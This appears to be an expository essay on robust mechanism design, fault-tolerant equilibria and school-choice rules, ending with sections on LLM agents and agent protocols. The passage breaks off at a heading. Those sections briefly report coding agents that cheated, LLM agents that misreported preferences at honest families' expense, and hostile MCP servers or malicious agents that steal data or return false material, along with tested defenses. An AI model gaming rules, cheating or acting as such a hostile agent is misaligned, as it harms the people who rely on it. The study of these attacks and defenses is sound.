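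Without immunity, rational players can also lose their reason to stay. Suppose each negotiator thinks that every other negotiator has a 1% chance of leaving. Staying then has an expected payoff of $2 \times 0.99^{\,n-1}$, while leaving has a certain payoff of 1. With 70 or more players, leaving is the better choice, so expecting a little irrationality from others is enough to make rational players leave too.

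An equilibrium is *(k,t)-robust* if it is $t$-immune, meaning that deviations by up to $t$ players never leave the others worse off, and if no coalition of up to $k$ players can gain by deviating, whatever up to $t$ others do. A Nash equilibrium is the (1,0)-robust case. Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may randomize, but many games have no robust equilibrium with $k$ greater than 1 or $t$ greater than 0.

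A robust equilibrium may still give players low payoffs. In the negotiation, everyone leaving at once is $(k,t)$-robust as long as $k+t<n$, because a player who leaves gets 1 whatever the others do, and nobody can gain by staying unless everybody stays. But each player then gets only half of what they would get in the fragile equilibrium.

Halpern (2008) argues in *Computer Science and Game Theory* that in any large system, some users probably won't respond to incentives as the designer expects. On the file-sharing network Gnutella, users who shared files gained nothing and risked lawsuits. Almost 70% shared no files, as self-interest would predict, but the top 1% of hosts supplied nearly half of all responses. These hosts helped the network, but a designer who assumed ordinary self-interest would not have predicted their behaviour.

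Distributed computing has a similar standard called BAR, for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. According to *Byzantine Game Theory* (2025), a BAR protocol must tolerate a constant fraction of Byzantine agents and give the rational ones enough incentive to follow it.

### Replacing a trusted mediator

A trusted mediator can make robust equilibria much easier to reach. The players privately tell the mediator what they know, and the mediator tells each of them what to do. With a mediator, the Byzantine generals could ignore their traitors, because the commander would give his order to the mediator, who would pass the same order to everyone. If the players have no mediator they all trust, they can try to get the same result by exchanging messages among themselves. Game theorists call this cheap talk, because the messages aren't binding and don't directly affect anyone's payoff.

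Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, study how many players are needed for messages alone to replace the mediator in an equilibrium that is $(k,t)$-robust with one. The last column gives the smallest group that can tolerate a two-player coalition plus one malicious player.

| Players needed | Assumptions beyond private channels | Result | Smallest group for $k=2$, $t=1$ |
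|---|---|---|---|
| $n>3k+3t$ | None about the players' motives | Exact, within a fixed time | 10 |
| $n>2k+3t$ | Known payoffs and a way to punish | Exact, but with no upper limit on the time | 8 |
| $n>2k+2t$ | A broadcast channel | Approximate | 7 |
| $n>k+3t$ | Cryptography, and players with limited computing power | Approximate | 6 |
| $n>k+t$ | The same, plus a public-key infrastructure | Approximate | 4 |

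In the approximate versions, a player may gain a small amount by deviating. A broadcast channel ensures that everyone hears the same message, and a public-key infrastructure is a trusted directory for checking digital signatures. If $k=0$, the first threshold is the one-third limit. The first four thresholds can't be lowered in general, although some games need fewer players.

Self-interested players are easier to guard against when the other players can punish them. A punishment is a strategy that leaves everyone worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to $k+t$ players don't join in. The threat deters a coalition that cares about its payoff, so each coalition member raises the minimum group size by only two instead of three. In their proof, Abraham and his colleagues treat a rational player as a Byzantine one that is "afraid of being detected". A malicious player may not have that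 fear, so each one still adds three.

All of these thresholds are for players who exchange messages in synchronized rounds. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) shows that the first threshold rises to $n>4k+4t$ if messages can take any length of time. The example then needs 13 players instead of 10, unless they accept a small error. If a punishment exists, each player can leave instructions, like a will, to carry out the punishment if an expected message never arrives. That lowers the requirement to $n>3k+4t$, or 11 players.

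The players still need private channels that nobody can intercept, and in the last row of the table they must trust whoever runs the key directory. Exchanging messages also cannot make the equilibrium more robust than it was with a mediator. For example, no mediator can stop a player from walking out of the negotiation, so messages cannot either.

### Fault-tolerant implementation

Eliaz studies a planner who wants an outcome that depends on what the players prefer. The players know one another's preferences, but the planner doesn't and has to rely on their reports. A choice rule lists the outcomes the planner wants for each possible set of preferences. Up to $k$ players are faulty, but nobody knows which ones. Faulty players may act against their own preferences in any way, whether because they are confused, malicious or want something the planner never considered.

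In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can do better than to bid their true value, whatever the others do. But one bidder's mistake can still keep the item from going to the person who values it most. Suppose three people value a painting at 10, 8 and 5. If the first two bid their true values but the third mistakenly bids 12, the third wins and pays 10.

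Eliaz therefore requires two things. First, the players' actions must form a *k-fault-tolerant Nash equilibrium*, in which each player's action is the best available as long as no more than $k$ of the others deviate, whoever they are and whatever they do. With $k=0$ this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium, and with $k=n-1$ each action must be best against anything the others might do. Second, the choice rule must allow the outcome, both in the equilibrium and after up to $k$ players deviate from it.

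Eliaz proves that a planner can meet both demands with at least three players and fewer than $n/2-1$ faulty ones, if the choice rule satisfies two conditions:

- **No veto power.** If at least $n-1$ players rank an outcome first, the rule allows it.
- **k-monotonicity.** Suppose the rule allows outcome $c$ under one set of preferences but not under another. Then there must be an outcome $b$ and a group of at least $k+1$ players who all liked $c$ at least as much as $b$ under the first set, and at least one of them must prefer $b$ under the second.

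The bound allows 3 faulty players out of 10, and 48 out of 100. The second figure is well above the one-third limit, partly because every report goes straight to a planner whom the players trust, so a faulty player can't tell different players different things.

The second condition keeps the outcome from depending on a single player. Consider a rule that allows any outcome that at least one player ranks first. One of three players prefers $a$ to $b$ and the other two prefer $b$ to $a$, so the rule allows both. If the first player comes to prefer $b$, the rule no longer allows $a$. This violates 1-monotonicity, which requires a group of two, because only that player had ranked $a$ above $b$. The planner would have to drop $a$ based on one player's report, and that player might be the faulty one.

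To prove the result, Eliaz constructs a mechanism in which each player reports everyone's preferences, proposes an outcome and names a whole number. With ten players, up to three of them faulty, the rules are:

1. If at least seven players report the same preferences and propose the same outcome, and the choice rule allows that outcome for those preferences, it wins.
2. If exactly six do so, their outcome still wins unless the other four agree on their own report and on an alternative outcome. That alternative must be no better for any of the four than the original, judged by the preferences that the six reported. It then wins instead.
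3. In all other cases, the player who named the highest number chooses the outcome.

Any four dissenters include at least one player who isn't faulty. That player can't gain from the alternative if the six are telling the truth, so they have no reason to support it. If the six are lying, the alternative may be better for that player, who then has a reason to expose the lie. The third rule keeps disagreements from becoming stable, because a player who wants a different outcome can always name a higher number.

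Even when nobody is faulty, this mechanism may have Nash equilibria that are not fault-tolerant and that lead to outcomes the planner doesn't want. Players who are all sure of one another's rationality could settle into one of these. Eliaz considers this unlikely, because each player would have to know exactly what the others expect the faulty players to do.

### When punishments become unusable

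In *Safe implementation*, Gavan and Penta (2025) have the planner specify a target outcome for each state of the world and a wider set of acceptable outcomes. A mechanism achieves Safe Implementation if every Nash equilibrium produces the target outcome and deviations by up to $k$ players still produce an acceptable one.

Mechanisms often deter deviations by threatening outcomes that the planner badly wants to avoid. The severity of these outcomes doesn't matter if all players are rational, because nobody triggers them, but players who make mistakes can bring them about.

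In Gavan and Penta's main example, three firms each have a monopoly in their own country. Firms 1 and 2 could expand abroad, but firm 3 is deep in debt and can't. A competition authority chooses between three policies:

- **Status quo (a).** Each firm keeps its monopoly.
- **Competition (b).** Each firm enters every market it can and shares it equally with its competitors.
- **Bankruptcy (c).** Firm 3 goes bankrupt, and firms 1 and 2 split its market and its debts. They keep their own monopolies.

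The firms know whether demand in country 3 is low, medium or high, but the authority doesn't. The rankings below come from an earlier version of the paper, Gavan and Penta (2023), *Safe Implementation*.

| Demand | Firms 1 and 2 prefer | Firm 3 prefers | Target | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | a, then b, then c | a, then c, then b | a | a, b |
| Medium | b, then a, then c | a, then b, then c | b | a, b |
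| High | c, then a, then b | a, then b, then c | b | a, b, c |

The authority wants competition unless all three firms like the status quo best. It can't accept bankruptcy when that is the worst outcome for most of the firms, perhaps because it would lack the political support.

When demand is high, all three firms prefer the status quo to competition, so they could all behave as if demand were low and keep their monopolies. To break up this collusion, the authority must offer some firm an outcome that it likes better than the status quo. The only such outcome is firm 3's bankruptcy, which firms 1 and 2 like best when demand is high. The mechanism therefore has to let firm 1 or firm 2 bring it about by refusing to collude.

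But if demand is low, the same move has the same effect, because the authority can't tell the two situations apart. Firms 1 and 2 rank bankruptcy last when demand is low, so neither has a reason to make the move, and the mechanism works in the standard theory. If one of them makes the move by mistake or out of malice, however, firm 3 goes bankrupt even though the authority can't accept that outcome. A safe mechanism therefore can't use bankruptcy, and the authority must settle for the status quo when demand is high. It can still bring about competition when demand is medium.

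How much safety limits the planner depends on which outcomes the planner will accept when players deviate. If the planner accepts only the target outcome, the possibility of even one deviation forces the planner to choose the same outcome in every state. Safety is much less restrictive in economies with divisible goods and suitably regular preferences, where tiny rewards and penalties are enough to guide behaviour. Gavan and Penta show that a planner in such an economy can achieve almost any target and keep the outcome as close to it as desired, even if just under half of the players deviate.

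Eliaz's mechanism can respond to preferences and still deliver an outcome the planner wants after several deviations. This is consistent with the first of these results because Gavan and Penta rule out every bad Nash equilibrium, while Eliaz allows bad ones that are not fault-tolerant. Eliaz's guarantee is therefore more useful where players expect faults, and Gavan and Penta's where players might trust one another completely.

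Safety can also be impossible. Suppose preferences are *rich*, meaning that any combination of strict rankings might occur, and the planner requires only that nobody gets their least preferred outcome after a deviation. If there are at least two outcomes, and no more outcomes than players, no rule that selects a single outcome can meet this requirement under any equilibrium concept. With three outcomes and three players, for example, each player might rank a different outcome last, so every outcome is someone's worst. The requirement then fails even if nobody deviates, so the impossibility comes mainly from the requirement rather than from deviations.

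Gavan and Penta's other impossibility result applies when preferences are rich and the rule can select any of the outcomes, depending on the state. The rule is then safe in Nash equilibrium only if every outcome is acceptable in every state, which makes the safety requirement empty. An older theorem shows that when there are at least three outcomes, such a rule must make one player a dictator who always gets their favourite, so a mistake by the dictator can lead to any outcome.

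*Safe Implementation in Mixed Nash Equilibrium* (Chopra, Gavan and Penta, 2025) finds a similar limit when players may choose their actions at random. A planner can then implement two well-known choice rules, the strong Pareto rule and the top-cycle rule, over certain ranges of preferences. But neither rule is compatible with a safety requirement that rules out even one outcome.

### The price of malice

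A mechanism that fails these tests may still do tolerably well with a few malicious players. Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer (2006), in *When Selfish Meets Evil*, introduced a measure of the damage, the *price of malice*. Let $\text{PoB}(b)$ be the total cost to the selfish players in the worst equilibrium with $b$ malicious players, divided by the lowest total cost that full cooperation could achieve, in the worst case over all versions of the game. With no malicious players this is the price of anarchy. The price of malice is

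$$\text{PoM}(b) = \frac{\text{PoB}(b)}{\text{PoB}(0)}.$$

A value of 1 means that the malicious players make no difference, and a higher value means that they do harm.

Moscibroda and colleagues apply this to a game about computer viruses. The owners of $n$ computers on a grid each decide whether to install protection, which costs 1. A virus then starts at a random computer and spreads through unprotected neighbours, and the owner of each infected computer loses $L$. An owner whose computer is in a connected group of $m$ unprotected computers expects to lose $Lm/n$, so a selfish owner buys protection only if $m$ is larger than $n/L$.

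Selfish computer owners buy too little protection. A group's total expected loss grows with the square of its size (Schmid, 2007), so splitting a large group reduces that loss. But the owner who protects the computer in the middle pays the full cost, while the neighbours get most of the benefit. Malicious owners make matters worse by claiming to have protection they haven't installed, so groups that look separate are still connected.

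If nobody suspects that there are liars, the price of malice grows roughly in line with

$$1 + \frac{b^2}{L} + \frac{b^3}{sL},$$

where $s$ is the number of selfish owners. Dabrowski (2006), in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*, gives this result for $b<L/2-1$. A few liars do little damage, but the damage rises quickly once there are more than about $\sqrt{L}$ of them.

The result can be very different if the owners know how many liars there are, but not who they are, and each owner prepares for the worst case. In a ring of 1,000 computers with $L=20$, for example, selfish owners can settle into runs of 49 unprotected computers separated by single protected ones. Each unprotected owner then expects to lose $20 \times 49/1000 = 0.98$, slightly less than the price of protection. If one of the supposedly protected owners is lying, the runs on either side merge into a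 group of 99, and each owner in the group expects to lose 1.98.

Now suppose everyone knows there is one liar and fears being next to it. Nobody will accept a run of more than 24, because the liar could join two runs of 24 into a group of 49.

| Situation | Length of each run | Total cost to selfish owners |
|---|---|---|
| No liar | 49 | 980 |
| One liar, whom nobody suspects | 49 | 1,077 |
| One liar, whom everybody fears | 24 | 524 |
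| No liar, full cooperation | 6 or 7 | 246 |

A liar raises the total cost by 10% when the owners don't suspect one, but lowers it by 47% when they fear one. The feared liar still does some harm, but fear makes the owners buy protection that they should have bought anyway for one another's sake. A false rumour about a liar would lower the total cost even further, to 501. The opposite happens when agents trust a protocol too much and drop their own precautions.

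The benefit depends on the owners being extremely cautious. If they instead think the liar is equally likely to be any of the supposedly protected computers, and weigh the risk accordingly, the runs shrink only to about 45. The total cost is then around 970, hardly less than with no liar.

Moscibroda and colleagues likewise find an improvement only for highly risk-averse players. In their game, fear can improve the outcome by at most a factor of $48/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 27, and the real gain may be far smaller. Dabrowski objects that the analysis covers only one game and uses different equilibria for suspecting and unsuspecting owners without much justification. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) later extended the price of malice to congestion games in which each player is malicious with some probability.

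### What AI agents would need to be like

These theorems don't require human players, so they also cover AI agents that satisfy the assumptions. One assumption is a reliable limit on how many agents deviate. This limit is hard to set for copies of one model because their errors are correlated. In a group of ten, the threshold $n>3k+3t$ allows at most three agents to deviate, so if three copies of the same model deviate together, the guarantee no longer holds if any other agent does too.

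Designers who rely on incentives would also have to know what the agents want. A single added sentence changed how often Vaid's coding agents cheated, which makes it hard to describe them by a fixed set of preferences. It is safer to count such agents towards $t$ than towards $k$. That requires larger groups wherever a threshold requires more players to tolerate a malicious player than a rational one.

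Punishments have to matter to the agent that would suffer them. If an agent runs for one task and then shuts down, it loses nothing from future exclusion, so the penalty would have to fall on its owner. The owner would then need enough control over the agent to make it comply.

The results of Eliaz and of Gavan and Penta also require every player to know every other player's preferences, which AI agents working for rival companies would rarely know. The first threshold for replacing a mediator doesn't require this, so it is easier to apply. But it does require a fixed group, private channels and a way to tell who sent each message. An agent that could create extra identities or take over other agents would change $n$ or $t$ while the protocol was running.

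Even an agent with clear preferences may not find its equilibrium strategy worth computing. Halpern gives the example of a game that pays \$10 for correctly stating whether a large number is prime, takes \$10 for a wrong answer and pays \$1 for not answering. The only Nash equilibrium is to give the right answer, but this analysis ignores the cost of computing it. If that cost is more than \$9, a sensible agent doesn't answer and takes the \$1.

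Fear of malicious agents would help only if it made AI agents take precautions that also protected others. When Berdoz and colleagues warned agents about traitors, the agents had no way to protect themselves, and their caution only made agreement harder.

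## What happens to participants who follow the rules naively

Participants who exploit a set of rules often harm those who follow it in good faith. Economists have studied this most closely in school assignment. Many cities ask families to rank the public schools they want, then assign places by a fixed procedure. A naive family ranks schools in its true order of preference, without considering how other families will rank theirs. Depending on the procedure, this can be completely safe or can lose the child a place.

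### Two ways to assign school places

Each school has a priority order over the students, based on factors such as distance, siblings at the school and a lottery. City officials set these priorities in advance, so only the families make choices.

Until 2005, Boston used a procedure that economists now call the Boston mechanism:

1. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school admits applicants in priority order until it is full, and these admissions are final.
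2. Each rejected student applies to their second choice. Schools that still have places admit these applicants in priority order, and again the admissions are final.
3. The same happens with third choices and so on, until every student has a place or has reached the end of their list.

Deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, makes every admission provisional until the end:

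1. Each student applies to their first choice. Each school holds the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected student applies to their next choice. Each school compares its new applicants with those it already holds, keeps the ones with the highest priority, and rejects the others.
3. Step 2 repeats until no school rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

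Suppose schools A, B and C have one place each, and three students all prefer A to B to C. Student 3 has the highest priority at A, and student 1 has priority over student 2 at B. Under deferred acceptance, all three apply to A, which keeps student 3. The other two then apply to B, which keeps student 1, and student 2 goes to C.

The Boston mechanism gives the same result if everyone is honest. But student 2 can do better by ranking B first. B then has no other applicants in the first round and admits student 2 permanently. Student 1, who ranks schools honestly, is rejected by A, finds B full and ends up at C, despite having priority over student 2 at B. Honesty is safe for student 1 only if student 2 is honest too. Student 2's strategy would not work under deferred acceptance, because B would admit student 2 only provisionally in the first round and then reject student 2 when student 1 applied.

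### Sincere and sophisticated families

Pathak and Sönmez (2008), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, divide students into sincere ones, who always report their true preferences, and sophisticated ones, who choose the best report given what everyone else does. A matching is stable if no student prefers to their own school one that has a free place or has admitted someone with lower priority. They prove that the Nash equilibria of the Boston mechanism produce exactly the stable matchings of a modified market, where sincere students lose priority to sophisticated ones.

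In the modified market, each school's top group consists of all the sophisticated students and the sincere students who like that school best. Sincere students who like it second best come next, and so on. The original priorities decide the order only within each group. In the example, B is student 1's second choice, so a sophisticated student 2 moves ahead of student 1 there.

Sophisticated students do at least as well in their best equilibrium under the Boston mechanism as they do under deferred acceptance. When a sincere student becomes sophisticated, the other sophisticated students never benefit and may do worse, so they have no selfish reason to share what they know. Sincere students usually face more risk under the Boston mechanism, but some gain from it because they move ahead of other sincere students who rank the same school lower.

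Boston's records contain evidence of both families who ranked schools strategically and families who did not. In *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (2006), Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues studied applications for the 2001–02 school year. A parents' group in the west of the city advised its members to put a less popular school first, or to follow a popular first choice with a "safe" second one. Many families evidently reasoned this way. For example, 151 students ranked the Lyndon elementary school first, and only 45 ranked it second. For the Quincy, the figures were 187 and 35. Both schools filled in the first round, so ranking either one second wasted a choice. Real tastes could also explain such a drop, but these two schools stood out from the others in their zones.

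Other families seem not to have known. Among elementary applicants, 391 listed schools that would fill up in the first round as both their first and second choices, and had no priority at their first choice beyond a lottery number. Of these students, 29% got none of the schools on their list. Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues also studied 159 unassigned elementary applicants who had listed more than one school. For one student at a time, they removed the oversubscribed schools from the top of the list and recalculated the assignment. In 64% of cases, the student would have got a school they had listed. It may not have been possible to place all of these students at once, since one student's gain might have taken another's place.

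The city reported that between 77% and 86% of students got their stated first choice, but that included students whose families had given up on their real favourite before filling in the form.

In July 2005 the Boston School Committee voted unanimously to adopt deferred acceptance. Superintendent Thomas Payzant had argued that such a system "levels the playing field" for parents who strategize badly or not at all (Featherstone and Niederle, 2016, *Boston versus deferred acceptance in an interim setting*).

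Their laboratory experiment suggests that the second group is large. Five students competed for two places at a "Gold" school worth 100 points, one at "Silver" worth 67 and one at "Bronze" worth 25. Three of the students were "Top" and had priority everywhere. Suppose all the Top students rank Gold first, and the two "Average" students rank Silver first and Bronze second. A Top student who honestly ranks Gold, Silver, Bronze then gets nothing after losing the lottery for Gold, because the other two schools fill up before the student's application reaches them. Ranking honestly earns a Top student 67 points on average and ranking Bronze second earns 75, while deferred acceptance would have given that student 89. Participants did stop ranking honestly under the Boston mechanism, but even with repetition and feedback their choices were far from the best response.

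### When sincerity pays

Pathak and Sönmez's theorem assumes that each school ranks all students without ties, but most real schools sort applicants into a few broad groups and break ties by lottery. Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm prove in *Playing on a Level Field* (2020) that with such coarse priorities, some students do better by being sincere, even in large markets. A sincere student is certain to apply to a popular school, and that certainty can deter competitors.

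For example, suppose two students both want the last place at school A and have equal priority there. Each also has a neighbourhood school that will admit them if they rank it first but will otherwise be full. A place at A is worth 10, a place at the neighbourhood school is worth 6, and a leftover place is worth nothing. A student's average payoff is then as follows.

| | The other student ranks A first | The other student ranks the neighbourhood school first |
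|---|---|---|
| Ranks A first | 5 | 10 |
| Ranks the neighbourhood school first | 6 | 6 |

Sincerity helps student 1 here only if student 2 is sophisticated enough to expect it and leaves A to student 1. If student 2 expects student 1 to rank A first no matter what, student 2 does better to settle for the neighbourhood school, and student 1 gets A for certain. That beats the average of 8 that each would get under deferred acceptance, where the loser at A can still claim the neighbourhood school. If student 2 is also sincere, or doesn't realize that student 1 is, both may apply to A and get only 5 on average.

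The field studies that Babaioff and colleagues review found similarly mixed results. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, and in Barcelona, sincere and sophisticated students both gained from the Boston mechanism, but sophisticated students gained more. In one part of Beijing, sincere students did better than sophisticated ones. In Amsterdam, students would have been better off under deferred acceptance.

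### Rules under which honesty is always a best choice

A mechanism is strategy-proof if nobody can do better by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. Deferred acceptance is strategy-proof for students who can list as many schools as they like. Applying to school A first doesn't hurt a student's chances at school B, because B's places stay provisional until the end.

This unilateral guarantee covers only the choice of report. Other people's mistakes can still change what an honest report achieves. Suppose that in the first example student 3 also has the highest priority at B, and that A prefers student 2 to student 1. If student 3 mistakenly ranks B first, student 2 gets A, student 3 gets B, and the honest student 1 drops from B to C. No other report would have helped student 1. (Fault-tolerant implementation, by contrast, also protects the outcome.)

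Small changes to the rules can remove the guarantee. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) notes that deferred acceptance stops being strategy-proof if students may list only a few schools, because a student who honestly lists only popular schools may end up with no place.

Participants also have to trust the organizer's claim that following the rules naively is safe, and organizers have been wrong. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), the US programme that matches new doctors to hospitals once told doctors this when it was running a version of deferred acceptance in which the hospitals apply to the doctors, and that version isn't strategy-proof for the doctors. Google made a similar false claim about its early advertising auctions. Both seem to have been honest errors, but a naive participant who believed the claims could have lost out.

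### People who misreport anyway

Many people don't report their preferences honestly even when honesty is the best strategy. In *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) recruited 1,714 medical students who had just gone through the US residency match, which was by then strategy-proof for applicants. In a similar matching task with money at stake, 23% of them misreported their preferences.

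Rates in ordinary laboratory experiments are higher. Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026), in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, collect earlier results for deferred acceptance in which 30–70% of participants were honest. In one of these experiments, 45–55% were honest under deferred acceptance, but 65–70% were honest under a modified version that is not strategy-proof, so strategy-proofness can't be the only reason people report honestly.

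Misreporting is harder to detect outside the laboratory because researchers can't see people's true preferences. They have to look for choices that make no sense under any plausible preferences, such as ranking a course without a scholarship above the same course with one. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* (2022) cites field studies of misreporting in Israeli psychology programmes and in Hungarian and Australian college admissions. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) reports that college applicants in Chile tended to omit places they thought they had little chance of getting, even when they had room left on their lists. Omitting an unreachable place does no harm, but applicants who underestimate their chances can lose a place they would have got.

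Deferred acceptance changes who is harmed by misunderstanding the rules. A family that honestly lists its favourites can lose out under the Boston mechanism, but under deferred acceptance it has made the best possible choice, and a family that ranks its options strategically can only hurt itself. Rees-Jones and Skowronek point out that families are still not on equal terms if some groups understand this better than others.

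### Making the safe choice obvious

*Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Li, 2017) proposes a stricter standard for people who find it hard to see that honesty is safe. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a participant might first depart from it, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if every participant has such a strategy.

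A sealed-bid second-price auction fails this test. Suppose a painting is worth 10 to a bidder. An honest bid of 10 gains nothing at worst, while a bid of 12 could at best win the painting for almost nothing, a gain of almost 10. To see that bidding 12 is still a mistake, the bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible rival bid. The higher bid changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 10 and 12, and then the bidder pays more than the painting is worth to them.

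In a clock auction, the price rises steadily and each bidder decides whether to stay in. The last one left wins and pays the price at which the second-to-last dropped out. If a bidder values the item at 10 and the price is 7, dropping out gains nothing, while planning to stay until 10 might bring a gain and can't bring a loss. Once the price passes 10, staying in risks a loss with no chance of a gain. This holds whatever the other bidders do, so the bidder never needs to predict their behavior.

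People bid more truthfully in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in Li's experiment, about half of the sealed bids followed the dominant strategy and about 40% were too high. It estimates from published results that human bids deviate from the truthful bid by an average of 9.3% with sealed bids, 5.8% with a clock that hides when others leave, and 3.5% with one that shows it. Li similarly found that most mistakes in matching disappear when participants take turns picking from what is left, as *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* recounts.

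It is less clear that obviousness itself is the reason. *Obviousness around the clock* (Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch, 2021) repeated Li's auction experiment and added intermediate formats. According to *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026), seeing the clock and seeing others drop out both helped, but making decisions step by step had no significant further effect.

Some students may misreport their preferences even though they understand the mechanism. *Loss aversion in strategy-proof school-choice mechanisms* proposes that some deliberately leave out a school they want to avoid the disappointment of being rejected. Making the mechanism clearer would not reduce that disappointment. In experiments, the same people report honestly or dishonestly depending on the score the experimenter gives them, which fits loss aversion better than confusion.

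School assignment also involves a tradeoff between obviousness and stability. Deferred acceptance is not obviously strategy-proof in general, and neither is any other mechanism that always produces a stable matching. Letting students take turns choosing schools is obviously strategy-proof, but it ignores the schools' priorities. A mechanism can be both stable and obviously strategy-proof only if those priorities have a suitable structure.

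### Language models as applicants and bidders

AI agents that apply or bid on someone's behalf could avoid many of these human mistakes. Hoshino and colleagues had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash play applicants in markets for jobs, high schools and nurseries, with five applicants and five places. The instructions for deferred acceptance came from an experiment with people and didn't mention that honesty was the best strategy. In the markets that allowed a direct comparison, the models were honest 95% of the time, compared with about 55% for people.

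Under the Boston mechanism, the same models often misreported their preferences. Those that misreported often got a better place than they would have if everyone had been honest, which left other applicants worse off. Each agent knew everyone's preferences, which makes manipulation as easy as possible, so agents in a real city would probably succeed less often. But a family that filled in the form honestly in a market full of agents that misreport would be in the position of student 1.

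Older and smaller models make more mistakes. Zhu and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, chosen because they still made enough errors to study. In a sealed second-price auction for items worth up to \$49, the models underbid by \$0.50 to \$5.30 on average, whereas people tend to overbid. When the auction used a clock, the models underbid by \$0.10 to \$1.20 on average. Asking them to think about what their opponents would bid made their bidding worse. Under deferred acceptance, the models ranked 4.2% of pairs of schools in the wrong order. Adding a short explanation that began "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate" cut this to 0.2%.

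Four newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5, bid within about three cents of the true value on average. Zhu and colleagues then reworded the description of the same auction to say that the winner pays a "price to win" set by the other bids. GPT-5 still bid correctly, but Claude Sonnet 5 went from bidding its exact value to missing it by \$8.70 on average. In many cases it had carefully worked out the best bid for an auction in which winners pay what they bid. The new wording was accurate, and an agent that trusts hostile messages can make worse errors.

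## Rules of conduct for AI agents on open networks

Agents with different owners need a common way to exchange messages before they can work together, and two widely used standards provide one. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in 2024, connects an agent to outside tools and data. A program called a server lists each tool it offers, with a plain-language description and the inputs the tool takes, and the agent calls the tool in a fixed format. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google developed and later donated to the Linux Foundation, lets agents hand tasks to one another. Each agent publishes a card that lists what it can do and where to reach it.

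### A shared format is not an enforced rule

Even a hostile agent has a reason to follow a message format, because a malformed request usually gets an error instead of an answer. But an agent that sends a false answer in the correct format gets no error. MCP can't ensure that a tool matches its description, and A2A can't ensure that an agent has the skills listed on its card, does honest work or keeps private information to itself. Both standards support login checks, but a valid login shows only that the caller has permission to connect.

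*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes a hostile MCP server that steals data while looking to the agent just like a legitimate one. Every message between the agent and the server can meet the MCP standard.

Who can enforce good conduct depends on who controls the agents. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three settings. An organisation that runs every agent in a system can control all of them. Organisations that share a platform can agree on rules, but none of them controls the others' agents. The open internet has no central authority, so nobody there can enforce a safety guarantee that depends on every agent behaving well.

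### A protocol with rules of conduct built in

The Agent Exchange Protocol (AEP) adds rules of conduct to the message format. Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *AEP*, designed the protocol and also ran the experiments that test it. An exchange under AEP works roughly as follows:

1. An agent that needs help contacts only agents that it has confirmed it can reach and has enough reason to trust.
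2. The agent that receives the request decides whether to share the material, remove sensitive details first or refuse.
3. The agent that asked checks the material before storing it.
4. Both agents sign a record of the exchange. The agent that asked also rates the help, which affects whom it contacts next time.

Wang and colleagues first simulated networks of 4, 16 and 64 honest agents, with two malicious agents in each network. One tried to extract private information and the other tried to get harmful content accepted. Agents that used A2A or broadcast requests to everyone they knew accepted all of the harmful content and leaked 29–67% of the private items. Agents that used AEP leaked nothing and accepted at most 5.4% of the harmful content. Accepted content entered an agent's work, but the agent did not necessarily obey it.

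The checks on what agents release and accept account for this difference. When Wang and colleagues removed them and kept the rest of AEP, leakage rose from 0% to 35.6% and acceptance of harmful content rose from 0% to 100%. Three other agent protocols, ANP, Agora and ACP, also accepted all of it.

A second experiment varied the share of malicious agents in a medium-sized network working on coding tasks. The malicious agents behaved normally until another agent asked them for help, then returned plausible but false material. Some A2A and broadcast runs added a filter, a small language model that screened messages for unsafe content. For each protocol, the table shows how much the group's score fell, relative to runs without malicious agents, when 10% or 40% of agents were malicious. It also shows the share of contacts that involved a malicious agent early and late in the run.

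| Protocol | Score lost at 10% | Score lost at 40% | Malicious contacts at 10% | Malicious contacts at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 1.7% | 100% | 33% → 33% | 33% → 33% |
| A2A with filter | 35.7% | 50% | 33% → 33% | 33% → 33% |
| Broadcast | 0% | 35% | 13% → 13% | 40% → 40% |
| Broadcast with filter | 0% | 30% | 13% → 13% | 40% → 40% |
| AEP | 0% | 3.5% | 17% → 0% | 50% → 0% |

When 40% of agents were malicious, AEP users at first contacted those agents more often than the other groups did, but later stopped. A2A and broadcast users kept contacting them. The filter could do little about this because it screened for unsafe text, and the false material looked harmless.

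Some of the other differences look like noise. A2A users had the same rate of malicious contacts at both shares, yet their loss rose from 1.7% to 100%, and at 10% the filter made their results much worse. The main comparison used only six tasks per run, so a few failures could change a score substantially. Wang and colleagues also built the simulation and set up the rival protocols themselves, so an independent test would be more convincing.

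The larger gap for partial compliance is that every honest agent in a run used the same protocol. The experiments therefore test how well AEP works against attackers, but not how well it works among honest agents that never adopted it. Its design suggests that it would work badly there, because AEP treats two agents as connected only once both have signed matching records. An agent that adopted it alone would have no other agent to ask for help.

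### How naive agents spread hostile messages

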